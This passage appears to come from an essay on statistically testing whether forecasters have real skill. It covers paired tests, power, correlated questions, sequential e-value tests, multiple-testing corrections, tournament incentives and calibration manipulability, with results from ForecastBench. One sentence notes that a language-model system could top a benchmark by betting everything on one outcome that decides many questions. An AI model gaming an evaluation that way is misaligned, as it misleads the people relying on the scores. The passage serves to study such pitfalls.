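where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of questions. Against a coin flip, the forecaster gained 0.16 on each of the two countries where spending rose, lost 0.24 on each of the three where he wrongly expected it, and gained 0.24 on each of the other five. The average is 0.08 and s is 0.22, so t = 0.08 ÷ 0.07 = 1.13. Pairing helps because, as *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) points out, the part of the expected score that comes from the events' own uncertainty is the same for all contestants. It drops out of the difference even though nobody knows the true probabilities.

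The ordinary paired test treats the questions as independent. This is doubtful when someone forecasts the same thing every year, such as whether there will be a war ten years later. Neighbouring forecasts then cover nine of the same ten years. In 1995 the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a version for forecasts in sequence, which uses a larger standard error when neighbouring differences tend to move together:

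DM = average difference ÷ √[(c₀ + 2c₁ + 2c₂ + ...) ÷ n]

Here c₀ is the variance of the differences, c₁ is the covariance between neighbouring differences, c₂ is that between differences two steps apart, and so on. If the covariance falls in equal steps to zero over ten years, the sum in the inner brackets is ten times c₀, and 30 yearly forecasts give about as much information as three independent ones.

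The Diebold-Mariano test's null hypothesis is that the two forecasters are equally accurate on average. According to Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, the test also assumes stationarity, meaning that the score differences behave the same way throughout the record. That is a strong assumption over several decades of politics or technology. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, add that the method used to estimate the covariances can dramatically affect whether tests of this type are valid. Three independent decades are far too few to estimate the covariances well.

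The bootstrap replaces the formula for the standard error with resampling. A computer draws ten countries at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and calculates the average score difference. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form an interval. Here the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.20. It contains zero, so the result is compatible with equal skill. The bootstrap also works for quantities with no simple standard error, such as the skill score. However, it relies on the sample being representative, and ten questions poorly represent all the questions someone might have asked. If some questions depend on one another, the computer should draw whole groups of related questions instead of single ones.

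### The power calculation

Small leads are common in forecasting tournaments, and most of them prove little. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes winning his mathematics department's tournament on the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002 Brier points over 64 matches. His rule of thumb is that the winner is almost certainly the best forecaster only with a lead of more than 0.02. He concluded that he had probably been lucky. (In a large field the problem is worse. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, showed by simulation that the winner need not even be among the most accurate entrants.)

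Suppose a forecaster's true advantage over the baseline is 0.02 Brier points per question, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2. Over n questions the standard error is 0.2 ÷ √n. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed average at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. For the observed average to clear that bar 80% of the time, the true advantage has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. So

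0.02 = (1.645 + 0.84) × 0.2 ÷ √n

which gives n of about 620. The same formula gives the other entries in this table.

| Standard deviation of the differences | Advantage of 0.01 | Advantage of 0.02 | Advantage of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 620 | 155 | 39 |
| 0.2 | 2,470 | 620 | 155 |
| 0.3 | 5,560 | 1,390 | 350 |

Halving the advantage quadruples the number of questions needed. Requiring 90% power instead of 80% would raise the central figure from 620 questions to about 860.

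By MacKay's algebra, if a forecaster's probabilities typically differ from the baseline's by 20 percentage points, luck gives the score differences a standard deviation of at most about 0.2. If the forecaster's probabilities are exactly right every time, the average advantage is 0.2² = 0.04. The figure of 620 questions therefore applies to a forecaster who differs from the baseline by about 20 points and gains half that advantage. MacKay's own example has the same ratio of average advantage to standard deviation. On evenly balanced questions, a forecaster whose probabilities are all ten points off has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400.

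In *the forecasting proficiency test*, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that identified the first superforecasters, gives a much lower figure of about 100 questions, which took the project nine months. The two figures can both be right if the forecasters differ more in skill. At a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 questions are enough to detect an advantage of 0.05 with 80% power. But even if the best members of a large crowd beat the ordinary members by that much, experts may not beat a good baseline, such as the current trend, by as much.

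Simulated tournaments support the higher figures. Metaculus Journal's *comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* simulated a contest between a perfect forecaster and others whose probabilities contained random errors, and repeated it 1,000 times. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the paired test found a significant difference less than half the time. In tournaments of 50 questions, the worst forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and one with half as much error did so about 24% of the time.

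A large tournament can collect several hundred outcomes on short-range questions. Collecting that many on long-range questions takes longer, and how much longer depends on how fast the organizers can write good questions. The next table shows how many years it takes, from the first forecast, for 620 independent questions to resolve.

| Questions asked | 1-year horizon | 10-year horizon | 25-year horizon |
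|---|---|---|---|
| All 620 at once | 1 | 10 | 25 |
| 50 a year | 13 | 22 | 37 |
| 20 a year | 31 | 40 | 55 |

Asking all the questions at once is fastest, but it makes the forecasts harder to treat as independent, because they all depend on the same stretch of history.

Most studies of long-range forecasts will have fewer questions than this, so their tests will often fail to detect real skill. With 100 independent questions, the result would be non-significant 74% of the time if forecasters had an advantage of 0.02, and 95% of the time if they had no skill. A non-significant result would therefore favour "no skill" by less than 1.3 to 1, which is very weak evidence. The same result from 620 questions would favour "no skill" by almost 5 to 1. Sceptics who cite a non-significant result should therefore also report how likely the test was to detect real skill.

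Reporting a confidence interval makes it harder to mistake an inconclusive result for evidence of no skill. A reader who sees only "p = 0.14" might think the study had found the forecaster to be no better than a coin flip. But the ten-country interval of −0.06 to 0.20 includes both zero and an advantage ten times as large as the 0.02 in the power calculation, so the study found out almost nothing about the forecaster's skill.

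### Questions that share a cause

All these sums assume independent questions. A single war could raise defence spending in all ten countries of the example, and a forecaster who expected rises everywhere would then look brilliant ten times over. Effective sample size expresses this as the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. If every pair of questions has the same correlation r between its score differences, the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)r times as large as it would be with independent questions. The effective sample size is therefore

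n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 questions and a correlation of r = 0.1 between each pair, the effective number of independent questions is 100 ÷ 10.9, or about nine. A correlation of 0.1 is hard to notice in a single pair, but it has a large effect here because 100 questions form 4,950 pairs.

| Number of questions | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 9 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 10 | 3 |
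| Unlimited | 100 | 10 | 3 |

As the number of questions grows, the effective sample size approaches a limit of 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation between questions. Even an unlimited number of questions would be worth 620 independent ones only if r were below 0.0016. Adding more questions about the same period and the same few causes therefore soon stops helping.

Correlation reduces power and, if ignored, also produces false positives. In the example with 100 questions and r = 0.1, the power to detect an advantage of 0.02 falls from 26% to 9%. A researcher who ignores the correlation would also reject a true null hypothesis about 32% of the time instead of 5%. A cause that moves all the score differences together shifts their average without spreading them apart, so the standard error calculated from their spread stays small. Neither the ordinary paired test nor a bootstrap over single questions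 can detect this problem from the record.

The correlation in the formula is between score differences, which is not always the same as the correlation between events. If two countries tend to raise defence spending together, a forecaster who is above the baseline for both will usually do well on both questions or badly on both. If he is above it for one and below it for the other, a shared shock helps him on one question and hurts him on the other, so the correlation between his score differences is negative. Forecasters with one big idea are therefore especially hard to test, since someone who expects faster AI progress than the trend on 50 benchmarks has made something close to a single bet.

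Nested horizons are an extreme case. In Tetlock's 1997 questions on nuclear war, a war in the fifth year would have settled all four horizons, and no war within 25 years would also mean no war within ten. If an event has a 10% chance of happening within ten years and a 20% chance within 25, the correlation between the two outcomes is 0.67. When a forecaster's probabilities are both above or both below the baseline, the two questions provide as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Asking many experts about one event has the same problem. A hundred answers can show how widely opinion varies, but they are all scored against a single outcome.

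Real questions usually fall into clusters, such as those about one region or technology, with strong correlations inside each cluster and weaker ones between them, so they rarely fit the formula's assumption of uniform correlation. If 100 questions form ten unrelated clusters of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each, they provide as much information as about 18 independent questions. If they form 50 unrelated pairs with the same correlation, they provide as much as about 67. A researcher who can ask only 100 questions therefore learns more by spreading them over many causes than by asking about one cause in detail. Spreading the starting dates over several decades also helps, but it requires the long waits shown in the table above.

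Estimating r for long-range questions requires several clusters or periods that have already resolved. A study with all its questions in one 25-year period cannot distinguish a skilled forecaster from one whose view of that period happened to be right. This is the sceptics' best statistical argument, and it applies equally to failures. If a group of experts all missed one large event, such as the end of the Cold War, that single error may explain their wrong answers to a hundred questions.

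### Checking results as they arrive

Researchers running a 25-year study will look at the results before it ends, but each time they apply an ordinary significance test, they add another chance of a false positive. In a simulation with 600 questions and two equally skilled forecasters, Henzi and Ziegel ran a t-test after 150, 300, 450 and all 600 outcomes, stopping if any result was significant. They rejected the null hypothesis 12% of the time instead of 5%.

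Their solution uses e-values, which work like bets against the null hypothesis. A bettor starts with one unit of money and bets it on the forecaster beating the baseline. If the baseline is at least as good as the forecaster, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the money ever grows to 20 units is at most 1 in 20. A researcher can therefore check the total after every outcome, stop as soon as it reaches 20, and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

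For the Brier score, each bet multiplies the money by

c ÷ m if the event happens, (1 − c) ÷ (1 − m) if it does not

where m is the midpoint between the baseline's probability and the forecaster's, and c is the probability that the bettor gives to the event. The midpoint matters because the Brier score favours whichever forecast is closer to the truth. If the baseline says 50% and the forecaster 70%, the baseline is the better forecast only when the true probability is below 60%. A bettor who adopts the forecaster's 70% has 0.7 ÷ 0.6 = 1.17 units after a rise and 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 after no rise. At a true probability of exactly 60%, the expected total is one unit, so the bet is fair.

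If the ten countries were independent, the bettor could multiply the results. The two rises in the 70% group would contribute 1.17 each, the three failures 0.75 each, and the five countries at 10% 1.29 each. The product would be about 2.0, far short of 20. At the same rate of growth, the forecaster would need about 43 questions to reach 20, while the paired test would reach significance after a little over 20 questions. The betting test needs more questions because it allows stopping at any time. Henzi and Ziegel found that a more cautious bettor, who sets c between the midpoint and the forecaster's probability, loses less power. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel use the same idea in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) to test calibration as outcomes arrive.

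Henzi and Ziegel's null hypothesis is that the baseline is at least as good as the forecaster on every question. Rejecting it shows only that the forecaster was better at some point. Choe and Ramdas give the example of a forecaster who is slightly better than the baseline on Sundays and much worse on the other six days. A powerful test would reject the null hypothesis, although any sensible user would prefer the baseline. Choe and Ramdas's method tests whether one forecaster is better on average, which is closer to what a grant-maker wants to know.

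A test on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019 compared the betting market with the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. The market was better by between 0.0006 and 0.0027 Brier points, and the e-value against the opposite claim reached 2,979. Its lead became clear only after roughly 10,000 games. Even tiny differences in skill are measurable when outcomes arrive every day, but a study of 25-year forecasts will never have close to that many outcomes.

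Long horizons also weaken these methods because the bettor can reinvest winnings only after an outcome is known. For rain forecasts five days ahead, Henzi and Ziegel therefore had to split the record into five interleaved series, multiply within each series and average the five results. They compared two forecasting methods at Brussels airport on about 1,700 days. The e-value exceeded 100 for forecasts one day ahead but was only 3.4 for forecasts five days ahead, although a Diebold-Mariano test on the same five-day forecasts gave a p-value of 0.0003. Ten-year forecasts made once a year would have to be split into ten series, each with one forecast per decade. Choe and Ramdas describe finding a more powerful method for delayed outcomes as a challenging open problem.

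When experts make all their forecasts on the same day, as in most long-range studies, multiplying e-values may be invalid even within a series unless the questions are independent. Averaging the e-values is always valid, but the average does not grow just because more questions resolve. For the ten countries, the average is 1.1. None of his forecasts could have produced an e-value above 1.67 against a coin flip, so the average could not reach 20 with any number of similar questions.

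## Ways to pass a test without skill

The tests described so far suit a single forecaster who is chosen before the outcomes are known and reports what he believes. Real tournaments can have hundreds of entrants, and outsiders mostly hear about the winners. Entrants also know how the organizers will score them and can choose answers to improve their scores.

### Luck among many entrants

Suppose 1,000 people answer yes/no questions by flipping coins, and a researcher tests each of them at the 5% level for being right more than half the time. About 50 will pass. If 20 of the 1,000 instead had real skill, and the test had an 80% chance of detecting it, 16 skilled people would pass along with 49 lucky ones, so about three-quarters of those who passed would have no skill.

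The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each entrant then needs a p-value below 0.00005, and the chance that even one coin-flipper passes is at most 5%. But only one or two of the 20 skilled entrants would pass. To restore 80% power, the organizers would need about 3.6 times as many questions, or about 2,200 instead of 620 for the forecaster in the earlier power calculation.

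Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a milder standard in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995). It lets some people pass by luck but limits their expected share among all who pass. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own cut-off, which is 5% times the rank divided by the number of tests. With ten entrants, the cut-offs rise from 0.5% for the smallest p-value to 5% for the largest. The researcher then finds the largest p-value that is within its cut-off and passes that entrant and everyone with a smaller p-value.

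| Rank | p-value | Cut-off | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.025 | no |
| 6 to 10 | above 0.20 | 0.030 to 0.050 | no |

Five of these people would pass an uncorrected test, but only the first would pass with a Bonferroni correction. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have certain forms of positive dependence.

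A reanalysis of ForecastBench in August 2026 shows how much this can matter. ForecastBench is a running competition, mainly for AI systems, organized by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and entrants see the market's price, which serves as a probability. In July 2026 FRI announced that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, and named one, Cassi, that ranked above them on the market questions. The reanalysis, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), tested whether any entry had beaten the market. Of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market at a 5% false discovery rate, and none did significantly better.

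| Entry | Average lead over the market (Brier points) | p-value | Cut-off at its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.000095 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.00019 |
| Next best | not given | 0.035 | 0.00028 |

Cassi and the superforecasters would both have passed an ordinary test. But most entries were clearly worse than the market, leaving about 90 that might have been as good. If all 90 were exactly as good as the market, about two would still come out significantly ahead by luck.

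Dominus found no winners only because the procedure was run separately for winners and losers. If Dominus had pooled the two, the hundreds of clear losers would have raised the cut-off for the next ranks to about 0.04, and both Cassi and the superforecasters would almost certainly have passed. But a 5% false discovery rate among some 440 discoveries allows about 22 false ones, and the two winners could easily be among them. Separate tests are therefore better for asking whether anyone beat the market. Dominus also used only 2,000 bootstrap resamples, which cannot produce a p-value below 0.0005, so a lone winner could not have met the first cut-off however large its lead. Cassi's p-value of 0.004 was too high in any case.

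The test compared entries with the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days after the price that entrants saw, so the headline that 442 entries did worse than the price they were shown is not quite right. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084. On the public leaderboard, 88% of entries scored no better than the later price and 75% no better than the earlier one. If the two prices' Brier scores differed by the same amount on Cassi's questions, Cassi's lead over the price it saw would be about 0.030. A bell-curve approximation then gives a p-value of about 0.0004, which is still above the first cut-off.

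Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be tested without a correction because other people had named them first. This is a good reason for the superforecasters, whom FRI chose as the human comparison in July 2024, before the outcomes were known, but not for Cassi, which FRI named because it ranked high on largely the same questions. Even the superforecasters' p-value may be too low, because it rests on 57 questions that they all answered on one day, and the bootstrap treated those questions as independent.

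### Are some professionals really better?

A researcher can test a whole group of forecasters at once by checking whether their scores are more spread out than luck would make them. D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2010), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, did this for 309 professional forecasters of American output and inflation between 1968 and 2009. They divided each squared error by the average for that quarter, so that forecasters weren't penalized for taking part in turbulent periods. Then they randomly reassigned each quarter's forecasts among that quarter's participants, and repeated this 1,000 times. The results show how scores would be distributed if everyone had equal ability.

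The table gives their results for output in the current quarter. A score of 1 is average, and lower is better. The luck range is the middle 90% of the reshuffled results.

| Group | Score of the forecaster who beat 95% of the others | Luck range | Worst score | Luck range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 309 | 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.33 | 21.5 | 3.7 to 15.8 |
| At least ten forecasts | 0.50 | 0.53 to 0.63 | 6.7 | 2.0 to 3.4 |
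| Same, without the worst fifth | 0.59 | 0.59 to 0.69 | 2.2 | 1.6 to 2.5 |

In the full group, the leaders did no better than luck would produce. Some had made only a couple of forecasts, and the best score for current-quarter inflation was 0.000. Among people with at least ten forecasts, the leaders looked better than luck, but so did most of the top half, because a few very bad forecasters had raised the average error. When the researchers removed the worst fifth, the leaders' scores were mostly within the range luck would produce. They concluded that most participants had about equal ability and that a minority were really worse.

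The study's last step makes it easier to conclude that forecasters are equally skilled. Removing people for bad results also removes some who were merely unlucky, so the remaining scores vary less than they otherwise would. Yet the forecaster who beat three-quarters of the remaining group did better than the range expected from luck for all four kinds of forecast in the study. The leads were small, between 0.015 and 0.077 on a scale where 1 is average. The evidence therefore fits modest differences in skill at least as well as it fits no differences.

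Later work on similar surveys found clearer differences between forecasters. Clements (2020), in *Are Some Forecasters' Probability Assessments of Macro Variables Better Than Those of Others?*, applied a bootstrap test to probabilities instead of single-number forecasts and concluded that some forecasters really were better. One explanation he explored is that newcomers find probabilities harder to give. Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, found that some forecasters in a European Central Bank survey consistently did relatively well in calm periods and others in volatile ones. A test run over a calm decade could therefore measure real skill and still pick the wrong forecasters for a volatile one.

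### Whether winners keep winning

A score reflects both skill and luck, and people at the top of a ranking have usually been luckier than average. Their next score therefore tends to be closer to the average even if their skill has not changed, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose forecasters' true average Brier scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, and luck adds a standard deviation of 0.2 on each question. The next table shows what to expect from someone who beat the average forecaster by 0.05.

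| Independent questions in the first test | Share of the variation in scores due to skill | Expected lead in the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20% | 0.010 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.025 |
| 400 | 80% | 0.040 |

The share due to skill is also the expected correlation between scores on two tests of the same length. A persistence test therefore ranks people on one set of questions and checks whether the same people lead on another. If 1,000 coin-flippers take two independent tests at the 5% level, only two or three will pass both.

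Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) describes a possible example of such a decline. In March 2026, four models from Google DeepMind stood above the superforecasters' median on ForecastBench's preliminary board. By April, as more questions resolved, only one remained above it. Good Judgment has an interest in this result because it sells superforecasters' services, but leaders picked from a large field should be expected to slip.

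The best-known persistence test comes from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Each year the project named the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters". Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that about 70% of them kept that status the following year, compared with the roughly 2% expected if rank were pure luck. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65. In a companion study of 743 participants and 199 events over two years, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) also found that skill was "surprisingly consistent over time".

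These figures rule out luck as the whole explanation, but they are less consistent with each other than they seem. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.65, only about 27% of the top 2% should still be in the top 2% a year later. Something besides individual skill, such as the project's treatment of its winners, may have helped keep 70% there. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* explains that the project placed them together in elite teams, whose members shared more news and asked one another more questions than other forecasters did.

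*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues, 2015) reports that superforecasters defied regression to the mean two years in a row. This result is hard to interpret because the superforecasters were also put in elite teams, which may have raised their accuracy enough to hide the decline expected as their luck faded. A cleaner test would have put a random half of them in elite teams and left the others where they were.

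Frequent updating can also look like foresight. In the forum discussion *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?*, one commenter points out that the best performers checked the news often and updated their forecasts, while many weaker ones left theirs unchanged. Some updated a day or two before a question closed, when the answer was already clear, which improved their time-weighted scores. This diligence is useful to a client with a question about next month, but it wouldn't improve scores in a study where experts give a single forecast for 25 years ahead.

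Small persistence tests can easily miss real skill. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* describes two rounds among public health practitioners in England during the COVID-19 pandemic, with minimal correlation between a person's scores in the first and the second. But only nine people took part in both rounds. With a sample that small, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, which is higher than the Good Judgment Project found.

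Checking whether the same experts do well in two successive rounds of 25-year questions takes at least 50 years if the second round starts after the first has resolved. A researcher can instead split the questions from one round in half, rank the experts on the first half and check the ranking on the second. This guards against luck on single questions, but an expert whose overall view of the period was right by luck could still do well on both halves.

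In *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (2023, final version 2025), Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock look for ways to identify good forecasters sooner. Any faster method has to get more information from each question or use more questions. Getting more from each question can help a lot. If a new score halved the effect of luck on each question without weakening the skill it measured, 25 questions would measure skill as reliably as 100 do now.

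### The forecaster who called the crash

Outside tournaments, forecasters often become famous for one spectacular success. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) uses a formal model to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement.

Suppose two forecasters see the same noisy signal each year about how far inflation will be from its usual level. Inflation and the error in the signal have the same standard deviation, so the best forecast is half the signal. One forecaster reports that, and the other reports the full signal.

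| | Careful forecaster | Excitable forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Share of extreme years (more than 2 units above normal) called in advance | 6% | 64% |
| Share of extreme calls that came true | 61% | 18% |

The excitable forecaster is no more accurate than someone who predicts normal inflation every year, but she correctly predicts ten times as many extreme years as her careful colleague. If a field has equal numbers of both types and we know only that a forecaster correctly predicted this year's extreme inflation, the odds are about ten to one that he is the worse type.

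Denrell (2013) says in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, a summary for managers, that the people whose forecasts were closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall. Those who made one or two contrarian calls that came true had better reputations, though they were wrong more often than right. The evidence comes from two laboratory experiments and from professional forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the *Wall Street Journal*.

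The result depends on how forecasters differ. In the example, everyone has the same information and only their reactions vary. If a few people had much better information, they would also call extreme years, and a correct call would count in their favour. A forecaster's false alarms can help distinguish the two cases, so an evaluator needs the whole list of their extreme calls. For decades-old predictions of wars or technological breakthroughs, that list often no longer exists, because people mostly preserve the hits.

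### Prizes that reward distorted forecasts

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only when forecasters want the best expected score. Many tournaments give prizes or titles to the top finishers, so their forecasters want the best chance of finishing at the top instead.

Suppose 100 entrants compete for one prize, which goes to the best actual Brier score, and all of them know that each of ten independent events has a 70% probability. If everyone reports 70%, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of the prize. If one entrant instead reports 100% on a single question, he wins whenever that event happens. His chance of the prize rises to 70%, even though his expected Brier score on that question worsens from 0.21 to 0.30.

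Once other entrants also exaggerate their forecasts, modest exaggeration is no longer enough to win. In an extreme case, 1,000 entrants each answer ten questions by choosing 0% or 100% at random, and the two outcomes of every question are equally likely. There is a 62% chance that at least one entrant gets every question right and earns a perfect score of 0. Someone who correctly answered 50% every time would score 0.25.

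In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen described this incentive to gamble in Metaculus tournaments that paid only the top few places. They added that such prizes discourage people from sharing what they know, since doing so helps their rivals. The gamble is easier when many questions depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes how a system could top a benchmark by betting everything on one outcome that affects many of its questions. For example, if an election decides 50 questions, a forecaster who answers them all as if one candidate were certain to win has a good chance of finishing first and a good chance of finishing last.

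One fix is to award the prize by lottery, with each entrant's chance of winning rising linearly with their proper score. Entrants then maximize their chance of winning by maximizing their expected score. However, a mediocre forecaster can win the draw, so the prize no longer identifies the best one. Organizers can still publish the scores, though a published ranking may bring back some of the incentive to misreport.

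### Copying, and calibration without knowledge

The simplest way to score well without knowing the subject is to copy a better forecaster. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench's index runs from 0 to 100, with 50 for an uninformed guess. Dominus calculated that an entrant who submitted the market price unchanged would score 70.9. The organizers' own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. The models given the price look skilled compared with an uninformed guess, but they would have scored higher by copying it. Some outside entries also stayed very close to the market, and one was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions. That does not prove copying, since a good forecaster might often agree with the market.

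Experts on long-range questions can pass a test without skill by copying one another's published estimates. Using the best forecast that was public at the time as the baseline prevents this, because a copier then gets a skill score of zero.

A forecaster can also pass a calibration test without copying anyone. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that someone with no knowledge of the events can become calibrated in the long run. If a fifth of the events came true in a steady pattern, he could say 20% every time. The result holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent picks to make him miscalibrated. He needs to see each outcome before making the next forecast and to choose some of his forecasts at random.

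A simplified method that Foster published in 1999 shows why this works. The forecaster uses only the probabilities 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each probability he keeps a balance, which is the number of events that happened after he gave it minus the number his forecasts implied. Suppose he has said 40% five times, which implies two events, and all five happened. His balance at 40% is +3. Suppose he has also said 50% twice, which implies one event, and neither happened. His balance at 50% is −1.

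If the balance at some number is exactly zero, he uses that number. Otherwise he can always find two neighbours like these, with a positive balance at the lower number and a negative one at the higher, because the balance at 0% can never be negative and the balance at 100% can never be positive. He picks one of the two neighbours at random, favouring the one whose balance is nearer to zero. Here he says 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4.

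If the event happens, it makes the 40% balance worse or the 50% balance better. If it does not, the effects are reversed. To see whether he gains or loses on average, multiply each balance by its expected change:

Event happens: (1/4)(3)(0.6) + (3/4)(−1)(0.5) = 0.075

Event does not happen: (1/4)(3)(−0.4) + (3/4)(−1)(−0.5) = 0.075

The two results are the same, so an opponent cannot push the balances in a bad direction faster than this. The small remainder comes from the ten-point gap between the two numbers, and a finer scale shrinks it. Over a long record, the balances become small relative to the number of forecasts, which is what calibration means. The choice must be random because an opponent who knew each forecast before choosing the outcome could make the event happen exactly when the forecast was below 50%, and no method would be calibrated.

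This forecaster has learned only from his own past errors, so his probabilities need not separate likely events from unlikely ones. Alvaro Sandroni showed in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003) that even a test that checks for patterns he has missed cannot reliably catch him if it has to be fair to every true expert. Suppose a test of any fixed length gives someone who reports the true probabilities at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Then someone who knows nothing can also have at least a 95% chance of passing, however events turn out.

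The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature had to reveal its probabilities first, the forecaster could report them and pass 95% of the time. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves in such a game does not matter if both players may randomize. So the forecaster has a random strategy that does equally well when he moves first and knows nothing.

Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni's *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008) extended the result to tests with no fixed end date, as long as the verdict at any time does not depend on what the forecaster would have predicted about later events. The paper also showed that there are tests ignorant forecasters cannot reliably pass, but these require predictions conditional on events that have not yet been observed.

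### Tests that ignorance cannot pass

Sandroni's theorem also does not apply to a test that isn't required to pass every true expert, such as a significance test against a coin flip. If the events are coin flips, even someone who reports the true probabilities will usually fail, and an ignorant strategist has no guarantee of passing either. Failing such experts does grant-makers little harm, since a forecaster who correctly says that nothing can be predicted does not help them rank dangers. Calibration tests, however, can be passed without skill. For example, someone who gives 50% to every event can never fail Spiegelhalter's test, because a forecast of 50% adds nothing to Z.

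Testing experts against each other can also keep an ignorant one from passing. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008) that a simple test can identify which of two experts knows the true probabilities, unless their forecasts are nearly the same. It multiplies the probabilities that each expert gave to what actually happened and compares the two products. If one expert reports the true probabilities, the chance that the other's product is ever 20 times as large is at most 1 in 20, whatever strategy the other uses. The logic is the same as in the betting tests. The minimax argument fails because an ignorant forecaster now has to do about as well as a rival who knows the true probabilities.

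The guarantee requires that one of the two experts is informed. If both are ignorant, the test will still rank one ahead of the other. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008), Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a stricter comparison that checks each expert's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. If one expert says 40% whenever another says 70%, the events in that group cannot happen at both rates, so at least one expert will eventually fail.

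A researcher can also restrict the theories that an expert may hold. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (2010), Al-Najjar, Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Weinstein consider experts whose theories resemble standard statistical models, with unknown quantities that can be learned gradually from data. The expert names a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about later frequencies, and the researcher then tests that prediction. An informed expert can pass this test, but an ignorant one cannot be sure of passing. However, the test may be unfair to an expert whose true theory is of a different kind, such as one who thinks that the causes of war change every decade.

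These theorems apply only partly to a study with a few dozen long-range questions. Foster and Vohra's guarantee holds over a long run of questions, which such a study never reaches. With 36 questions spread over eleven possible probabilities, each probability would be used about three times, too few for the balances to even out. Their method also requires feedback after each question, which experts don't get if they make all their 25-year forecasts on one day.

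Sandroni's theorem is harder to dismiss because it also applies to short tests, including those of forecasts made on a single day, if the test has to be fair to true experts however the events are related to one another. The theorem doesn't apply if a researcher assumes that the events are independent, but the verdict then depends on that assumption. The theorem also shows only that a strategy for passing without knowledge exists. Finding it may take far more calculation than anyone can do, and the theorem gives no evidence that the experts in past studies were trying to use one. It is therefore no reason to think that a particular good record was faked, but it is a strong reason not to accept a pass on a calibration test as proof of knowledge.

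Comparing two experts can work with a few dozen questions if they disagree enough. Suppose one correctly gives 70% to each of a series of independent events and the other gives each 50%. Each expert's product is the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes, multiplied together. On average, the first expert's product becomes 20 times as large as the second's after about 36 questions. If the true probability is 60% and the first expert reports that, it takes about 150.

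## How forecasts made 10 to 30 years ahead turned out

People who say that experts cannot forecast usually cite Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). For almost 20 years he collected probability forecasts from specialists in politics and economics and waited for the outcomes. He gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 people, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014).

A typical question offered three answers that covered every possibility, such as growth in a country's GDP below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. According to the online summary *Expert Political judgment*, experts rated each answer from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10, and Tetlock scored them on calibration and discrimination. Each expert answered for four countries, two inside their specialty and two outside it, so Tetlock could compare specialists with informed outsiders.

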